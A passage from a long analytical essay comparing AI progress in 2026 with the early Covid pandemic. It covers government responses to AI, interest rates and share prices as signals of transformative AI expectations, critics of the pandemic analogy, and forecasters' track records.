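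This amends Krakovna's argument, because it means that how governments behave before a crisis is a poor guide to how they behave during one. The main reason to doubt that this carries over to AI, raised by a commenter, is that staying at home protected the person who did it, so much of the pandemic response came from self-interest. An AI company that stops by itself loses business and is still exposed to whatever its competitors build. Another commenter thought that even a strong reaction would delay AI progress by only a few years, because better algorithms would let people keep improving AI despite the restrictions.

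Jan Kulveit, who had put AI research aside to work on Covid, listed the conditions under which its lessons transfer in *Hinges and crises* (2022). The crisis must unfold over weeks or years rather than hours, governments must have some role, the risk must be at least partly visible, and the public must be engaged in some way. He also stressed that crises make extreme policies possible. Before 2020, hardly anyone in the West would have considered closing the borders completely or keeping whole populations at home for months. The policies governments adopt in a crisis can depend on whether somebody has a proposal ready, and people can write those proposals years ahead.

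### What governments did in 2026

Officials said a great deal about AI in the autumn of 2026, which suggests they were more attentive to it than many had been to the virus. But they imposed binding rules on almost nobody.

U.S. President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments said the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), which does not limit what either country can build.

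The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The meetings show that AI has both presidents' attention, and the incident channel could be useful in an emergency, but nothing in the published terms restrains anyone.

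In the United States, the main result of the autumn was a voluntary accord, which Trump signed at the White House on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to assess them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, offered "steady hands" and proposed no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

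Some members of Congress wanted much more. A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill would restrict companies more than anything else proposed that autumn, but it has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

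Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They publicly promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing done "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets signatories skip testing without clearly breaking their promise.

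Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable, and compared them with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres cannot order member states to act, so his call drew attention to AI risks without binding governments to the deadline.

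Only the investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, compelled anyone to do anything. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The subpoenas require companies to provide information, but not to make their models safer. The agency is using an old power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it can act without waiting for Congress. Anthropic said that the investigation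 could lead to changes in how it designs its models, so companies may eventually have to do more than provide information.

These are the new measures from one autumn, and older laws still apply. For example, the European Union passed a binding AI Act in 2024.

### How close this is to February 2020

WHO was already urging governments to act in February 2020. Guterres is in much the same position now, since as head of the UN he can warn governments but not command them. Judged by what anyone had to do differently as a result of the warnings, the autumn of 2026 looks a lot like February 2020, which the UK inquiry called a lost month.

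It also bears out Shah's caveat about crisis mode. In mid-September PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as increasingly urgent and Washington as unwilling to move. Governments took two months to act on Covid. By early December, Congress had taken longer than that and had passed neither the safeguards nor the ban. Under Shah's assumption of several years, this delay is not yet a disaster. The pace of diplomacy implied by Guterres's deadline is more worrying. He allowed a year just to develop a framework, and on METR's trend, AI's time horizon will more than triple in that time.

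Governments have different reasons for inaction this time, though. Many of them want more AI, whereas no government in February 2020 wanted more infections, and once deaths mounted, most agreed on the aim and argued about the means. Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China, as Berkowitz recalled, and he praised the executives at the White House for the "unbelievable growth" he expects from their work. He has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times story. Because he has heard the warning and rejected it, the delay in Washington is largely a choice, and more information will not necessarily change it.

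Wei Dai's prediction therefore looks better than Krakovna's. AI risk did become a political dispute, but an odd one, because some of the people asking for restraint run the companies it would apply to. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Officials who prefer to wait can find experts who support them much more easily than they could have by mid-March 2020.

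Governments are better placed than they were in early 2020 in one respect, because proposals for responding to AI already exist. In early March 2020, Martin recalled, most of Europe considered full lockdowns completely infeasible, and within weeks governments were imposing them. For AI, the drastic option is already written as a bill, and milder options include an auditing scheme and a list of starting points for a treaty. These are proposals in a drawer, in Kulveit's sense. A ban cannot pass in December 2026, but a frightened Congress may turn to one after a serious accident, whether or not it is well designed.

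## The investors' version: whether markets are missing AI as they missed Covid

Investors have a stronger motive than politicians to act early on a warning, because selling shares in February 2020 avoided a crash, while calling for lockdowns risked looking hysterical. Yet US share prices reached a record on 19 February, almost three weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency. The financial version of the analogy is that investors overlooked a pandemic while the case counts were public, so they may be overlooking AI too, and people who see it coming can profit or at least protect themselves.

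This conflicts with the efficient-market hypothesis, the view that market prices already reflect publicly available information. If the hypothesis is right, nobody can expect to get rich from METR's graph, because anyone can look it up.

### How late investors were in 2020

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 34% in 23 trading days, from 3,386 on 19 February to 2,237 on 23 March. Three of the 15 worst days in US market history came between 9 and 16 March, according to *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels* (2021). The index then rose 29% between 24 March and 17 April. By 8 June it was back at its pre-pandemic level, although the WHO still said the pandemic was getting worse (*Mining the Relationship Between COVID-19 Sentiment and Market Performance*, 2021).

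Investors had noticed the virus before the crash, but they treated it as a Chinese problem. *Taking the pulse of COVID-19* (2020) describes how Chinese shares such as Alibaba and the travel company Ctrip plunged when China locked down cities in late January, while most other shares barely moved. European indices led the later fall, once Europe had become the centre of the epidemic. The reaction looks slow because the virus was already spreading between countries.

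But investors could have taken the danger into account and still pushed share prices to a record high. Suppose that on 19 February they saw a 10% chance of a pandemic that would cut prices by 34%. The right discount would have been about 3.4%, small enough for a few good earnings reports to offset. In hindsight 10% was far too low, but SARS and Ebola had both faded without a global crash.

Investors reacted within a day of Italy starting its lockdowns on 23 February. *US Equity Risk Premiums during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) estimates the extra return they required for holding shares instead of safe assets. On 24 February this premium jumped to about 40% a year over the shortest periods, but stayed near 8% for the period ending in December 2022. Investors expected a severe but short crisis, which was roughly correct for shareholders.

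Investors reacted a few weeks late, but then moved faster than most governments. The S&P 500 reached its low on 23 March, the day Britain ordered people to stay at home.

### What interest rates should show

The most developed case for trusting investors about AI is *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis), a January 2023 forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. Their argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They argued that if investors expected it soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Rates would be high whether investors expected AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, because in both cases people would have less reason to save.

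Suppose a woman spends $100 this year and, because of AI, expects to spend $130 next year. In the simplest version of the standard model, the value she puts on an extra dollar falls in proportion to how much she spends, so a dollar next year is worth about 77 cents to her now. To lend a dollar, she would want $1.30 back, plus about a cent because she prefers to have things sooner, which is about 31% interest. If she expected to spend only $102 next year, she would accept about 3%. When most people expect to be much richer, few want to save and many want to borrow, so interest rates rise.

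Economists write this as r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending, and ρ covers impatience and the chance of dying. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

The risk of extinction raises ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who can borrow $10 for a year at zero interest and thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out before the loan is due. The borrower expects to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when the expected repayment equals the $10 borrowed.

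Actual rates were nowhere near these levels. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates in their historical data had never exceeded 5%. They then calculated how much various forecasts should add to the 30-year rate, assuming that AI brings either 30% annual growth or extinction:

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
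|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The last row is for someone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years. Rates that high would have been impossible to miss, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years. Either AI was further off than many researchers thought, or investors were badly wrong and somebody could make a fortune from their mistake. Chow and colleagues put the amount at stake in US government bonds alone at $1 trillion or more. They leaned towards trusting the market but noted that Paul Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff Krakovna used, had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds.

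Their historical evidence is weaker than their theory. Real rates tended to be higher before periods of faster growth, but the data cover only four countries over a few decades. None of the four grew by close to 30% a year then, so only the model supports the most dramatic rows of the table.

### Whether Covid is a counterexample

Investors looked just as unworried in February 2020, but that lapse lasted less than four weeks, from WHO's declaration to the fall of 24 February. It does not show that they can overlook something for years, and they have had nearly four years since Chow and colleagues published their post.

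A defender of the analogy could measure the lapse in doublings instead. With the virus doubling every three days, those 25 days contain about eight doublings, which would take almost five years for AI's time horizon at METR's rate of one every seven months. But investors read and trade in calendar time, so they would have more than a thousand trading days to study AI, compared with the fewer than 20 they had to work out what the virus meant.

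How the lapse ended matters more than how long it lasted. Investors had case counts for weeks, but they sold only when a European country began locking down towns. If they respond to events of that kind and not to trends, they could misjudge AI for as long as it causes no comparable event. The difference between weeks and years is therefore good evidence against a simple oversight, but weaker evidence against a shared error of judgement.

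The profit motive is also weaker for AI than it was for Covid. Someone who bet on a crash in February 2020 made money in March and could still use it. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues, argues that a bet on transformative AI ties up money until it loses its value, because the winner will be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. An investor who expects AI soon will therefore spend more instead of betting, and one person's spending cannot move interest rates. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, added that no financial analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

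Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argued that a bet pays off while money is still useful if other investors change their minds some years before AI arrives, and fails only if AI takes over too suddenly for them to do so. That is a fair answer for a slow takeoff, but the bettor still has to guess when others will be persuaded, and may run out of money first.

Economists also disagree about whether AI would raise interest rates. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen if the gains go mainly to shareholders. People who depend on wages expect to be poorer, so they want safe savings, which pushes interest rates down.

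Some evidence favours that direction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied the yields, or returns, on US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. It was small and statistically insignificant for the other 13.

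If the effect is real, bond investors pay attention to AI progress but respond in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted. Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations, including Maresca's, and do not claim to know which is right. Removing two or three particular releases can make the result statistically insignificant. Still, their study makes it much harder to read a low real rate as a forecast that AI is far away.

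### Share prices in 2026

Shumer runs an AI company and invests in others, so he gains if people take AI more seriously. The $1 trillion software sell-off he cited soon spread to financial firms, commercial property brokers, freight companies and data providers, according to *Divergent*, a note from the asset manager Robeco. Robeco observed that investors had gone from worrying that AI was overhyped to fearing that it could automate large parts of the economy.

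In January 2020 investors marked down Alibaba and Ctrip, the companies most obviously exposed to the virus, and left most other shares alone. The software sell-off shows that investors were paying attention to AI, but they could again have identified the first victims correctly and underestimated how far the damage will spread.

Investors have also put enormous sums into AI's likely winners. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion and went public on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*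 (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value, $1.3 trillion, at the same closing price. The two valuations imply different share counts, about 18 billion and 13 billion.

The investors who bought Anthropic's shares at its IPO had heard about AI, and they accepted a good deal of risk. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, but the company lost $42 billion that year and warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026). They also bought on a day when US share indices were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

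Investors can value a company at more than a trillion dollars without expecting transformative AI. Apple is worth $5.1 trillion, and nobody thinks it will make the economy grow by 30% a year. Share prices cannot reveal a fear of extinction, as Chow and colleagues hoped interest rates would, because a high price reflects only the futures in which shareholders survive to receive their returns.

The same distinction applies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027 and computing clusters costing a trillion dollars, and he later founded an investment fund with the same name. He therefore has a financial interest in how other investors see AI. A fund that invests in what AI companies need can do very well if those companies keep spending, even if AGI arrives much later than 2027 or not at all. Its profits would show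 that he was right about the spending, which is a much more modest forecast than AGI by 2027.

### Real interest rates in 2026

Real interest rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues wrote. The US 30-year real rate rose from about 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 3% in August 2026, near an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year rate, which had also been 1.6%, reached 2.95% in early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

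If expectations about AI explained the whole increase, the 30-year rate would fall between the second and third rows of the table, but there are other explanations. The US government is running a deficit of around 6% of GDP, and central banks no longer buy bonds to hold yields down. Heavy borrowing to build AI also raises rates, regardless of how rich people expect AI to make them or how much it eventually changes. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, largely to pay for data centres.

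Strategists at ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank also suggested that investors may be anticipating an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, 2026). Both banks sell investments, and a productivity boom is a more attractive explanation for clients than a debt problem. Even on ING's estimate, AI's effect is small. A fifth of the 1.4-point rise since 2022 is about 0.3 points, less than the table's figure for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043. This comparison is rough, because ING was not measuring that rise.

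The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for the rise in long-term yields and thinks AI has little to do with it. After the midterm elections in November, investors sold AI shares because they feared tighter rules for data centres. Brooks reasoned that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have dropped that week. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he reports that the ten-year rate investors expected to prevail a decade later did not fall. But a single week is a weak test, and Brooks had already been blaming deficits to his newsletter's subscribers for months. By contrast, Yardeni, whose firm sells research to investors, reports in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026) that yields fell sharply during an earlier AI scare in mid-October, despite two bad inflation reports.

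Rates also fluctuate too much for small differences to mean much. The 10-year real rate rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%*, 2026). That ten-day rise of 0.29 percentage points is as large as the rise one would attribute to AI over almost four years using ING's figure of one fifth.

A very large effect would still show up in interest rates. If investors thought transformative AI had an even chance of arriving within five years, and the simple theory were right, the 30-year real rate would be about 15%. It is about a fifth of that. Bond and share prices are therefore compatible, because investors can expect AI companies to earn a lot of money without expecting ordinary economic life to end. Investors, at least, have noticed AI. A believer in the analogy can still argue that they are wrong about how large its effects will be,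 but the crash of 2020 is poor evidence for this, since investors corrected the same mistake about Covid within weeks.

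## The case against the comparison and its messengers

Critics answered Shumer within days of his February 2026 essay. Most agreed that AI had become much more useful but thought a pandemic was a poor model for what would happen next. Some also asked why anyone should trust Shumer.

### Other things AI might resemble

The newsletter writer Max Read suggests in *A.I.'s pandemic moment* that deindustrialisation or the internet is a better precedent than the pandemic. Both transformed society over several decades, and there was never a day when everyone found out who had been right. He thinks their most striking effects were social and political, so anyone who watched only the headline economic figures might have missed them.

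If AI is like deindustrialisation, national output and employment could look healthy while particular trades and towns decline, and no single month would settle the argument. One of Read's readers, who works in technology, recalled factories that stayed open but went from 1,000 workers to the 100 who ran the robots. If AI is like Covid, it will change almost everyone's life within weeks, and hardly anyone will still be arguing about whether it matters. Delay also does its harm more slowly in deindustrialisation, where a month of neglect matters little but twenty years can ruin a region.

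Read does give the pandemic comparison some credit. A year earlier, AI enthusiasts had described artificial general intelligence as a threshold the world would suddenly cross. He preferred a comparison with an event that people had lived through and that left the world worse but recognisable. He took the popularity of the pandemic comparison as a sign that opinion was converging, with fewer people expecting a sudden singularity and fewer dismissing AI as a scam.

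John Coogan, a host of the technology show TBPN, published *AI Is Not Covid* on the day he interviewed Shumer. He complained that infections follow a logistic curve, but his more original objection was about who needs to worry. Anyone could catch Covid, so it made sense to warn everyone. He argued that coding agents matter much less to a surgeon he knows, who might get a better deal on his booking software but whose patients still want him to operate. A teacher may find pupils more distracted by video feeds, but parents won't soon leave their children with a humanoid robot. Coogan thought February 2026 was the wrong time for such people to make drastic changes.

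On this view, a person's risk depends on how close their work is to software. One of Coogan's readers called AI "reverse COVID", because people who work with their hands or face to face have the least to fear. Unlike the pandemic analogy, this view implies that programmers' jobs will change a great deal while nurses' jobs barely change. But Coogan mainly considers direct effects. The pandemic closed a teacher's school whether or not she caught the virus. If many office workers lost their incomes to AI, they would pay less of the tax that funds schools.

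In a Fortune commentary of 20 February 2026, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work on technology policy at the Abundance Institute, objected to Shumer's tone. They describe AI as an opportunity that may become "the greatest democratizing event of all time". One of their examples is a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's life-threatening condition and find experts who could help. They expect people who use AI to benefit, and they worry that frightened voters will push legislators to restrict it. They want tax credits for workplace AI training and more laws like Montana's, which limits government interference with people's use of AI.

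They are right that the pandemic comparison leaves out AI's benefits. Nobody in February 2020 had a story about the virus like that father's about Gemini. But a frightening tone is not evidence that a forecast is wrong, and their own advice is closer to Shumer's than they admit. They accuse him of wanting "preppers rather than creators", but he too urged readers to practise with AI every day.

### The sales pitch

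The writer Haley Nahman felt her chest tighten as she read Shumer's essay. About halfway through, she noticed that the warning had become a pitch for adopting AI immediately. In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, she asks who Shumer is, how he would benefit if people took his advice, and how a sales pitch differs from an opinion piece. She also points out that he proposes no policy change or collective action, only that readers start paying for AI and get ahead of everyone who hasn't.

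Alarm can be good publicity, because a product said to be about to upend the world may attract buyers. But it is also risky for an industry that would rather avoid regulation, as Chilson and Frazier complained. Someone who cared only about sales might have written an article like theirs instead of Shumer's. Shumer's financial interest is therefore a reason to check his claims, but it does not show that they are false.

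Checking is especially important with Shumer because so much of his evidence is his own experience. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of a Meta language model, and called it the world's top open-source model. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* said that outside testers struggled to reproduce his results and some accused him of fraud. He apologised and said he "got ahead of himself", but VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* noted that he had not fully explained the discrepancy.

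Readers can reasonably discount his story of AI building an app by itself in four hours, but they have less reason to discount METR's measurements, which he did not make, or the warnings of people with less to sell, such as Rosenfeld and Jurkovic.

A subtler version of the objection concerns the word "AI". In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) accepts that AI is real but calls the promised AI future vaporware, meaning software that a company advertises but never delivers. Until about 2022, he writes, people tended to call what computers could already do "machine learning" and what they could not yet do "artificial intelligence". Now people use "AI" for spam filters, the most advanced models, and systems that exist only in forecasts. Karpf thinks this helps the industry, presumably because the products that work make the forecasts sound credible.

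His point shows a difference between AI and Covid. The virus people feared in February 2020 already existed in Wuhan and only had to spread. Most of what Shumer warns about requires AI that nobody has built yet, so he has to be right about both future inventions and how fast people adopt them. Altman avoids this problem by saying that existing models are enough to change society, but he then needs evidence for that claim.

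### Who saw Covid coming

Some people who now warn about AI can reply that they were early on Covid and that others laughed at them. Altman made this point when he recalled OpenAI's copper door handles and the article that mocked them.

Reports from the time partly support this picture of the technology industry. In early February 2020, when China had counted 563 deaths, Business Insider reported that a sign outside the offices of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked visitors not to shake hands. On 13 February, Stanford Global Health (2020) summarised a press article that said the tech industry was worried even though local officials considered the virus contained. When the United States had 14 confirmed cases, Smothers made fun of business leaders "with no medical expertise to speak of" in a Vice piece, *Can handshakes spread coronavirus*, and told everyone to wash their hands.

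These precautions reflected worry more than insight into the pandemic. Handshake bans and copper door handles protect people from germs on hands and surfaces, but Covid spread mainly through the air. In Nikkei Asia's *No handshakes, no deals*, one investor said his firm had paused every deal in China and some elsewhere in Asia. Much of China was shut at the time, so the pause required little foresight about what would happen in San Francisco.

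Most of the industry carried on, even though its people were used to working with exponentials. The RSA Conference, a big computer security event, went ahead in San Francisco in late February. Its organisers said that only about 1.2% of the expected attendees had cancelled, according to Engadget's *Coronavirus bursts Big Tech's bubble* (2020). Mobile World Congress, a phone trade show in Barcelona with 100,000 visitors, was an exception, but its organisers cancelled it only after large companies withdrew.

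Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, understood exponential growth but still underestimated the virus. On 4 February a friend asked him about it. Two minutes later he replied that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the virus was worth watching. By the end of March both of the friend's parents had Covid. In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), he wrote that he had accepted by mid-to-late February that millions might die, but had taken several more weeks to act accordingly. He blamed his fear of ridicule more than his reasoning.

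Aaronson wished he had listened to a group of outspoken outsiders that included Bill Gates, the investor Paul Graham, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. Earlier that month, he had drawn complaints of alarmism when he introduced a reader's essay in Aaronson and Ebin's *First it came for Wuhan*, one day before Austin found its first cases. In the comments, he praised Graham's Twitter account as arguably more informative than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that Graham linked to many experts. Part of the outsiders' skill, then, was knowing which epidemiologists to read.

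The commenter David Karger asked Aaronson how many people with a reputation for unreliability had turned out to be wrong about the virus. Karger wrote that someone's guess always comes true, and that this is no evidence that the next guess will. Aaronson answered that the people who had warned early still deserved more trust, especially those who had been right for the right reasons and had recommended the right actions.

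Karger was describing a selection effect. People remember the warnings that came true and forget most of the others. As a made-up example, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 commentators warn about every new disease, and the other 900 warn only when the evidence persuades them. If the evidence in early February 2020 persuaded 90 of those 900, then 190 people warned early about Covid, and 100 of them would have done so whatever the virus was like. A person chosen at random from the 190 would probably be a habitual alarmist.

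Economic forecasters show a similar pattern. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) showed that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and three years of professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation published in the Wall Street Journal. The experts who had a big success by defying the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. They are therefore more likely than their colleagues to be right when an extreme event happens.

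The early Covid warnings were more than luck. China had locked down Wuhan, the virus was spreading between countries, and anyone could cite those reasons in public. Even so, a single correct warning deserves limited credit until someone has looked at the person's other warnings.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, did look at the record of one of the best-known early warners. His post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who was telling Americans in February 2020 that they had a civic duty to prepare. In 2014 she had raised a similar alarm about Ebola and quoted an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year, but there were about 30,000. Alexander does not count this against her, because she had said that Ebola might become a catastrophe and that people should prepare in case it did.

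Alexander argues that the people who were early on Covid were not necessarily better at predicting it. On 20 February, superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, gave only a 3% chance that cases would reach 200,000 within a month, which they did. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely, yet she advised readers to buy essential supplies. Alexander thinks people like Piper stood out because they took a 10% risk of disaster seriously, while others waited for proof.

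If he is right, a good record on Covid is a reason to listen when someone says that AI might be dangerous, but not to accept their estimate of how likely the danger is or how soon it will come. Such a record therefore supports Shumer's modest claim that a 20% chance justifies a warning, but not his claim that other office workers are certainly next.

Skill at reading an epidemic curve may not carry over to forecasting AI. Graham (2020) explained that television journalists and politicians had confidently compared the virus to flu because they were used to getting away with bad predictions. Most of their predictions are vague or about the distant future, so they are seldom caught, whereas errors about an epidemic soon become obvious. Forecasts about AI often have the same faults. "Massive disruption" has no agreed definition, and a prediction made in 2026 of change within one to five years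 cannot be clearly wrong until 2031.

An epidemic curve also measures what people fear, or something close to it, because a roughly known share of infections end in death. Nobody knows how many jobs disappear when METR's time horizon doubles, and someone can see where a three-day doubling of infections leads without having any special insight into job losses. The people on Aaronson's list also disagreed about AI. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether it would take off suddenly, and Hanson thought it would not. Both were early on Covid, so that record can't be used to decide which of them to believe about AI.

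### The record on AI itself

A better test of the people who warn about AI is how well they and their critics have predicted AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow. These are some of the results:

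| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
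| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Although they had the most to sell, their forecasts were more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who had nothing to sell. This counts against dismissing the warnings as marketing.

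Todd's results are less independent than they look in the table. He explains that his early forecasts were too low mainly because he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Anyone who got that one question wrong would have been too low on several tests at once. Some forecasters also did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, although the median was 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test.

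Forecasts of very fast AI progress have also missed. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's creators, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted. They raised that figure to roughly 75% in July.

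AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks bold public predictions, reached a result that seems to contradict Todd's. Of the five forecasts settled in its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by September 2026, four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Amodei expected it to write 90% of code, Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. The correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

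Five forecasts are a tiny sample, and the site picks attention-grabbing ones. Still, the correct one was about a test, and three of the four wrong ones were about work. That fits Todd's table, in which forecasters underestimated AI on tests but were right that the economy would carry on much as before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a similar gap inside the AI companies. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long as those AI manages at 80% success in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those it manages at Google.

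Some sceptics have changed their position accordingly. In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams conceded in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the record on capabilities seems to favour the people he affectionately calls crazy. In 2022, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning that mathematics gold medal by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams still doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments are now about speed and scale. Read's and Coogan's objections are of this kind, so Todd's results do little to weaken them.

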